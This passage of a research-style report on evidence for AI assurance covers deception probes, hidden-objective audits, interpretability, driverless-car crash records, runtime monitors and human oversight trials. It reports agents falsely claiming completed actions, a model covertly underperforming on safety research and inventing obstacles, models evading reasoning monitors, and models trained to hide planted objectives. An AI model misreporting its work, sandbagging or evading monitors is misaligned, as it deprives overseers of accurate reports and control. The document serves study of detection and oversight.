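| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Such a probe would still be useful for choosing which responses to review. Of 100,000 responses, it would flag 1,096, including 97 of the 100 deceptive ones. Staff would have about a hundredth as many responses to read, and only about one in 33,000 of the unflagged responses would be deceptive. But staff would need another way to tell which flagged responses were actually deceptive, and a single flag would be poor grounds for calling a model deceptive.

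### Deception without instructions

These figures apply only if a probe works as well in deployment as it did in the study, and results from 2026 suggest that it may not.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as a conflicting order from a manager or a limit on searches, but left it free to report honestly. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model compared each agent's reports with a record of its actions. It classified 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, but none of the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs on which it reached a verdict.

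Zhang and colleagues then tested a probe for false claims on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a false claim. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, well within the range of the earlier study. But with a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it detected only seven of the 37 runs, or 19%. It detected 21 at a 2% false alarm rate and all 37 at 5%.

The false-alarm rates are also a bigger problem than they appear, because they apply to each turn and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs, and a rate of 5% would do so in about 56%. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make these shares smaller.

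The result comes from few cases. The researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model whose weights are public, and applied the probe to its activations rather than to those of the models that had made the false claims. A probe on the deceiving model might do better, but many outside assessors have no access to its activations, so the replay is a fair test of what they could do today.

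Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception within one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The spontaneous cases came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to. On these cases, probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. The gap was much wider when the probes were used to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed cases identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous cases.

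Transfer in the other direction was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999. Researchers might therefore do better to train probes on spontaneous deception, although results from one model and one set of scenarios cannot establish this. A language model labelled the spontaneous responses, and in a check of 120 of them, its labels matched a human's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

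Other studies report mixed results. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes transfer between small models from different families, and between lies in role-play and lies in a bluffing game, but the models were instructed to lie in every case. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe trained for a particular type of deception ranked among the best three for that type in only eight of 16 cases.

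### What a probe actually tracks

A probe can also pass its tests without tracking what its makers intended. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from the model's activations.

The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival. A probe trained only on the honest ally cases could therefore be tracking either. In one model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, a probe trained on honest cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, an almost perfect ranking in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit.

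In another model, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on honest cases held back from training. On deceptive cases, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. An outside verifier could repeat the honest-case test on the second probe any number of times without discovering this fault.

The game is very simple and its prompt states the secret bit, so the probes may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu does not claim that this caused earlier probe failures. Still, the example shows that a verifier has to test a probe on cases where the intended property is present without its likely substitutes, or the reverse. Testing a deception probe this way requires cases of deception with reliable labels.

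Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such cases are scarce. Chughtai also worked on the study that reported the AUROC of up to 0.999. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare simpler cases to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whatever its owner believes. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may similarly be following a reflex.

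A model that lies in a test may also be playing a role rather than trying to deceive anyone real. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When researchers asked it who would write the benchmark's prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot.

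Researchers could label deception by reading models' written reasoning. This works when the intention to deceive appears in that reasoning, but it misses deception that never appears there. Smith and colleagues think this and other workarounds are useful but insufficient.

An assessor does not always need to determine intent. If the refund agent tells a customer that it has sent a payment when it hasn't, the customer is harmed whether or not the agent meant to deceive, and the payment log is enough to label the report false. Zhang and colleagues label runs by comparing reports with records. A probe validated on such cases could support a claim about false reports, but the validation would not show whether the probe could detect a model that deceives its testers to protect a hidden objective.

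### Searching for planted objectives

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

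Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internals, did clearly better than a team without access to the training data. This comparison does not isolate the value of the tools, because the training data alone may have revealed the objective. Three successes out of four are also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

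Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger, repeatable version. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

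| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue, with another AI model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only black-box access. Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly reduced it on models with the stronger training against confession. On one group of those models, success averaged only 22% across all tools. If an assessor started with a 5% estimate that a model had a hidden objective, a search with that detection rate that found nothing would lower the estimate only to about 3.9%, even if the tools never raised false alarms.

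Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. For models that wrote fake solutions to pass programming tests, one internal tool identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Today's best models are far more capable than Haiku 4.5 and may make better use of the same tools.

Newer tools may also do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool outperformed those without it, and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic also used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being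 tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas an objective that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise describes it as unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

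The benchmark also does not measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent makes ten guesses every time, so its score does not show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

### A protocol for outside verifiers

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which outside verifiers would try to reproduce internal evidence from a developer. The developer claims that the model reliably behaves a certain way in a given context, for instance that it refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, and supplies three pieces of evidence in addition to ordinary refusal rates.

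| Evidence | What it should establish | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model's activations distinguish prompts to which the claim applies | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components makes the model refuse much less often | An effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Training comparison | The relevant internal structure appeared during safety training | Any positive difference |

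The verifier or another independent body fixes these thresholds in advance, and the contract with the developer can only make them stricter. The verifier reruns the developer's code in a trusted execution environment, so the weights and training data stay secret. Both sides agree on a computing budget beforehand, such as one day on a single H100 chip, so that the verifier can't search indefinitely for a bad result. The verifier then publishes a report whether or not it could reproduce the evidence.

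Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching for models with 405 billion or more, because secure environments cannot yet run models that large without prohibitive overhead. Training comparisons require the weights from before safety training, which developers may refuse to share for competitive reasons. A first pilot might therefore have only two of the three kinds of evidence, and only for models well below the largest.

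The thresholds also need work. The false-claim probe that Zhang and colleagues tested would have passed an AUROC threshold of 0.95, although it detected only 19% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. A minimum detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would be more informative. The threshold of "any positive difference" is too lenient, because random variation would produce one about half the time even if training had changed nothing.

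A more basic limit is that the protocol requires a claim that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, which suits "refuses to help with biological weapons" but not "has no hidden objective". The pilot would therefore leave out the claim that, by Seth and Sankarapu's argument, most needs internal evidence. It could still establish whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence at all.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a probe could be reproducible without being correct, and that a developer could train a model to look good to the verifier's probe. They reply that no single piece of evidence is decisive, and that agreement among three pieces would be more convincing. This is reasonable if the three can fail independently. But a developer might use the same labelled examples for the probe and the training comparison, so one labelling mistake would affect both.

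Patching offers a more independent check, though it may disagree with a sound probe. Luikham changed the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction in its activations that separated deceptive from honest responses. The most effective direction came from the last token of the prompt, yet a probe at that position barely detected spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). Subtracting the direction made 86% to 97% of spontaneous fabrications honest, but subtracting a random direction did so 35% of the time, which shows why such experiments need controls.

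### Is interpretability too immature?

Critics of such proposals can point to years of disappointing results. Researchers once hoped to understand models neuron by neuron, but single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's activations into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes and, in one case, no better than random baselines. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall.

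Leading laboratories have also become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering models to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, which Seth and Sankarapu described as the exception. One reason is that methods based on reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team now works on monitoring activations directly and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

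In November 2026, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what an individual neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

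Other groups reached compatible conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations involve about as few neurons as they do sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire, 2026) found that neurons have concise descriptions and predictable activity.

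This matters for assurance because neurons are part of the model, so two assessors with the same weights have the same neurons. Two sparse autoencoders may differ if they were trained differently. Using neurons also requires no labelled examples of deception. However, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Facts are also still spread over many neurons, so being able to read individual neurons is not enough to read a whole objective.

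Seth and Sankarapu accept that the field is immature, so they propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support. This answers the objection about immaturity for narrow claims about refusals or false reports, but no recent work comes close to a complete account of a model's objectives.

### Hidden objectives and deception against the working standard

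None of the methods for hidden objectives or deception meets all three conditions for an established method.

| Method | Published procedure | Known error rates | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for deceptive responses | Yes | Only for particular test sets; detection at 1% false alarms ranges from 19% to 99% | Possible on open models |
| Searches for a hidden objective | Yes | Detection rates for planted behaviours, but no false-alarm rate | Possible with Sheshadri and colleagues' published models and agent |
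| Activation patching | Yes | None for hidden objectives | Requires access to activations |
| Training comparison | Yes | None for objectives that arise naturally | Requires both versions of the weights |

Methods for detecting deceptive responses exist, but they have not been validated. More labelled cases would help, especially from real use. Anthropic's team already investigates incidents in which models tried to cover up disallowed actions, and confirmed cases could be used to test probes that were not trained on them.

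Auditing games for hidden objectives could start to measure the missing false-alarm rate by including models with no planted objective. If auditors made no false accusations across about 60 such models, the rate would probably be below 5%, by the rule of 3/*n*. Even these models might not be true negatives, because no method yet exists to confirm that an ordinary model has no hidden objective of its own.

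## Monitoring and field records of deployed systems

Once a system is in service, its operator can record how it handles real inputs and what happens to people as a result. These records include situations that no tester thought of. They can also show error rates too low to measure in a laboratory. A test of 3,000 refund requests that finds no errors cannot distinguish a rate of one wrong payment in 10,000 from one in 100,000. But if a bank's agent handles a million requests a year, the higher rate produces about 100 wrong payments and the lower rate about ten. However, customers are subject to these errors while the operator collects the evidence.

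### The record of driverless taxis

Automated driving has the best-developed field record of any use of AI. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires operators to report crashes, so the crash counts do not depend on what Waymo chooses to publish. No national rule requires operators to report mileage, so Waymo publishes those figures voluntarily.

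Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders have checked it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, while people often do not report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the reports. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

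The last row of the table comes from this study and the others from Waymo. All the figures leave out freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

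Waymo's rate for serious crashes corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even this small count is informative, because the true reduction would be between 85% and 99% if chance were the only source of error. For the crashes in the IIHS study, the 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75%.

The choice of human baseline can affect the result more than chance does. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 in their IIHS study. Waymo adjusts the police figures upward for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but this would only raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study uses the average for the whole urban area. The reduction in injury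 crashes in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's comparison and about 76% by the IIHS study's.

Some claims still lack enough data. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but based this on only two Waymo crashes. With three crashes involving cyclists, the true rate of such crashes could be from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, so Waymo's record would be clearly better only if it had zero or one.

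A lower crash rate than human drivers' does not show that a car is safe enough. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues note that whether cars drive as well as a person could is a different and equally legitimate question. Waymo also had fewer people to injure, since about half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty. The empty cars are unlikely to explain much of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployment was as large as the reduction in crashes with injuries.

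This comparison is close to an established method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, describes the procedure, and anyone can download the data and repeat the comparison. But the correction for unreported crashes has no confidence interval, and outsiders have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They cannot calculate comparable rates for other companies because those companies publish little or no mileage.

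### Why few other AI systems have such a record

Driverless taxis have countable harms, a natural measure of use, a human baseline and a bounded setting. The bank's refund agent has most of these, but a general-purpose assistant has hardly any.

| Condition | Driverless taxis | Refund agent | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harms | Operators must report crashes | Wrong payments appear in the accounts, but wrong refusals only if staff look for them | Users may never learn that an answer was wrong |
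| Measure of use | Miles | Requests | Messages, which may concern a joke or a medical decision |
| Human baseline | Drivers in the same area | Staff decisions on the same requests | Unclear, since the user might have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing |
| Bounded setting | City streets with little snow | Refunds under £200 | Almost any task |

Even other machines that move around in the physical world may lack these advantages. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar systems, treats automated driving as a useful reference but not a template. General-purpose robots have to interpret open-ended instructions and handle unfamiliar objects. They also have no response that is always safe, because a robot that stops while carrying a heavy load may drop it.

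The problem is greater for effects that spread through society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI's effects on work, education and political radicalisation as diffuse and hard to study. For effects on mental health, it recommends real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as for a new medicine. If a developer chose at random which users got a new version first, the other users would provide a baseline. Such a trial could show whether the new version is worse than the old one, but not whether people would be better off with neither.

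### Runtime monitors and what they miss

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs, and can raise an alarm or block an action. Some monitors are simple rules, such as a bank's spending limit. Others are language models that read an agent's actions and chain of thought. A monitor's log contains only what the monitor caught, so a month without alarms could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed a problem.

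*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a serious monitoring failure. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it framed the work as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two framings.

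The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. For assurance, the main problem is that the model hid its underperformance.

A monitor that reads one run at a time would probably struggle to detect this pattern. Even under the capabilities framing, the model left about 84% of the items unfinished, so one more unfinished item would hardly stand out. Detecting the pattern takes many runs. A tester needs about 490 independent items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 16% and 10%. The bank could use the same kind of comparison to look for a hidden tendency in its agent.

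Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on what the model writes there. OpenAI reports that the Astra models could evade such monitors when testers instructed them to. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

An operator can estimate how much a monitor misses by comparing it with a separate check. Suppose the bank's monitor flags 40 faulty decisions in a month, and a review by staff independently finds 30, of which the monitor had flagged 12. The monitor therefore caught 12 of the 30 faults that staff found, or 40%. If it catches the same share of all faults, the total is

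40 / 0.4 = 100.

The two checks together found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate of undiscovered faults is too low if some faults are hard for both checks to detect, as covert underperformance may be.

Monitoring for misuse can also miss cases. Casper and Mindermann cite a September 2025 attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude, which Anthropic detected and blocked. This shows that such monitoring can work, but not how many other attempts it missed. Attackers can spread their work over several accounts to avoid detection, and stricter monitoring may obstruct researchers with legitimate reasons to test the system.

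### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal harm that monitors did not prevent, but turning them into evidence takes a lot of work. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from NHTSA's database, which described 977 separate incidents. Companies had filed updates as new records, and sometimes a company and its contractor had both reported the same crash. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the incidents from their comparison, for instance because a person was driving or the car had merely run over debris. Nearly all the written descriptions were partly redacted. The researchers consider this process unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want one main record per crash, a standard scale for injuries, a note of who or what was driving just before impact, and mandatory mileage reports.

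General-purpose AI has no comparable system. Casper and Mindermann recommend shared incident reporting, noting that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data. Such a system would also have to record how much people use each product. If reports about an assistant rise from 100 to 200 a year while its use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. The true incident rate may have changed differently, because people's willingness to report can change too.

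A single incident can still refute a claim. A driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit and thrown into its path. One event is little help in estimating a crash rate, but it is strong evidence against any claim that the car behaved safely just after a collision. In an assurance case, it would be a defeater for that claim.

### Assurance cases that change with the data

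Lee and colleagues propose connecting the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that monitoring results update the case. The operator has to decide in advance which result will reopen the case.

For example, the bank claims that its agent pays at least 95% of valid requests without help. Staff could check a random sample of 400 valid requests each week and reopen the assurance case if the agent failed on 20 or more. If the true failure rate is 3%, the check would raise a false alarm about one week in 50. If an update doubles the rate to 6%, the check would catch it in the first week about 80% of the time. At three minutes per request, the review takes 20 hours of staff time a week. Staff have to sample from all requests, not just complaints, because some customers give up after a wrongful refusal.

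The same method would not work for rare failures. If the agent pays the wrong person once in 10,000 requests, a weekly sample of 400 would contain such a payment about once every six months. The bank would have to check every payment automatically or accept that it would find out late if the agent got worse.

Waymo's crash record supports the claim that the company has been releasing safe software, but it is much weaker evidence that the latest version is safe. The crash rates combine all the versions Waymo has used, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. At the current rate, its cars have a serious crash about once in 90 million miles. If an update made such crashes five times as frequent and the fleet drove five million miles a week, the first one would still take nearly four weeks to occur on average. Waymo therefore judges each new version before release,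 using tests and a safety case, and uses the field record afterwards to check whether this process works.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic audits cannot keep up with AI agents that organisations create and change within hours or days. They compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that they rely on documents and lack the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. They propose adapting the continuous monitoring that companies use in cybersecurity. In their method, software collects evidence from many tools, converts each result into a success or failure, and combines the results into a status for each claim, system and organisation. They demonstrated it by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails onto Microsoft 365 Copilot.

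Automating checks would help with claims that go unchecked because checking takes too much work, but not with claims that no method can check. It can also make a weak method look better than it is. For example, a deception probe that misses most cases would still report success every minute. Converting results into successes and failures also hides how uncertain they are, so a display should show each check's error rate beside its result. Lupo and colleagues scored their own framework as ready for continuous assurance, but they used a benchmark they had designed.

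### Updates, long tasks and interacting agents

Some assurance targets, such as the sequence of models behind a product, hardly exist until a system is in use. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may change these models outside the operator's control. Attestation would reveal such a change. Without it, the bank can send the agent the same few hundred old requests every night and investigate if the answers shift. This would reveal large changes but could miss one that affects only unusual requests.

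A claim can also stop being valid even if the model doesn't change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in tools, tasks and human behaviour among the causes of this. For example, if customers learn which phrases get a refund approved, the error rate measured last year no longer applies.

Agents that work for a long time have more opportunities to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time but a 1,000-step task only about 37%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so success on short tasks doesn't determine success on long ones, and the operator needs records of complete long runs. The survey adds that an early mistake may become apparent only when there are few ways left to recover, so a monitor that checks only the final result may detect it too late.

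Agents can also cause a failure together even when each works as intended. Suppose a shop's agent marks an item as returned only after the bank has refunded the customer, while the bank's agent issues the refund only after the item is marked as returned. The customer never gets the money. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. On the open web, agents from many owners meet without anyone planning it, for example on Moltbook, an AI-built social media site. Casper and Mindermann describe such interactions as largely unpredictable and their risks as poorly understood.

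The Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), traceable identity, interruptibility and multi-agent stability. The practices behind these principles vary widely in maturity.

| Practice | State in mid-2026, according to Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|
| Credentials that identify an agent | The strongest agreement so far, though compliance is uneven |
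| Protocols for communication between agents | In use, with standards still developing |
| Monitoring an agent while it runs | Tools exist, mostly inside individual systems |
| Detecting and remedying harm across systems | Less mature |
| Managing many interacting agents, and the outside components that agents depend on | Still research |
| Using AI to oversee AI | Still research, and nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned |

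Even the most mature of these practices support only modest claims. For example, a credential can show whose agent emptied an account, but not how likely an agent is to do so. Restricting an agent's permissions gives stronger assurance, because the operator can check what the agent can access without predicting what it will try to do.

### AI systems that oversee other AI systems

People cannot review everything that large numbers of agents do, so developers increasingly use other models to review it. Casper and Mindermann write that developers now use their own models throughout their companies, including to automate safety evaluations and oversight. They warn that this makes it harder for a company to tell whether its oversight works.

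An overseer also needs assurance evidence that it reports the violations it sees. It might fail because it lacks the ability, or because it shares a blind spot or an unwanted objective with the model it oversees. Reading a sample of the runs it approved is a weak check when violations are rare. If one in 1,000 approved runs contains a violation, a person who reads 300 of them has only about a 26% chance of finding any. Planting known violations is more efficient, but an overseer may recognise planted cases, just as other models recognise tests.

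Researchers are working on several alternatives. In debate, two capable models argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can decide between them. Researchers are also trying to calculate how reliable a chain of overseers would be if each supervised a somewhat stronger model. Another proposal uses a system that pursues no goals of its own, but estimates the probability that an agent's next action would violate a safety specification and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Casper and Mindermann report that some versions could come with limits on the error rate. These limits would depend on an adequate specification.

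This gap is more urgent because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse on safety research, which includes building and testing monitors. A developer that delegates this work to a model could end up with weak monitors without knowing it. The developer can reduce this risk by including tasks with known solutions and by comparing the model's results on safety research with its results on other work of equal difficulty.

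Outsiders can currently do little of this. Developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight, and even basic measurements are missing, such as how often an AI system has subverted its controls. Casper and Mindermann suggest secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities see this internal use. That would give the authorities some of the access they lack, but they would still need a validated way to tell a good overseer from a bad one.

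## Human oversight, explanations and social effects

Some claims in an assurance case concern people as well as machines. The bank could guard against a hidden tendency in its refund agent by having staff review every refusal, but this helps customers only if the staff notice wrongful refusals. The bank therefore needs evidence about the reviewers, the explanations they receive, and what happens to customers afterwards.

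### What the EU asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applications or select job candidates. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), override the system's decisions and stop it. The article sets no detection rate or other measure of success.

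The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person independently caught 70% of false matches, together they would catch 91%. But the second person would add little if both tended to trust the system in the same cases.

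Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while testers count how many errors the overseers detect and correctly override. Checklists are quick, but oversight that doesn't work may pass them. Empirical tests need specialist staff, may not apply to other settings, and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

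### Do people catch an AI system's errors?

Telling people about automation bias does not reliably protect them from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's own advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

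The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

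Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

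People may also follow advice they have reason to think is unfair. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, yet participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well, so some may have put results ahead of fairness. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

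*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had AMIE's help. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

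Warnings about specific cases may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be smaller in practice, because the rating models may detect errors inserted by researchers more easily than errors the models would have made themselves.

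These mixed results are consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the meta-analysis's 370 effect sizes from 74 studies and notes that only ten of the studies included feedback on how decisions had turned out. Most of this research therefore cannot show whether overseers would improve if they learned which errors they had missed.

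### Measuring oversight with planted errors

An assessor can measure oversight by planting known errors in a system's output and counting how many the overseers catch. The assessor also has to count false alarms, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error.

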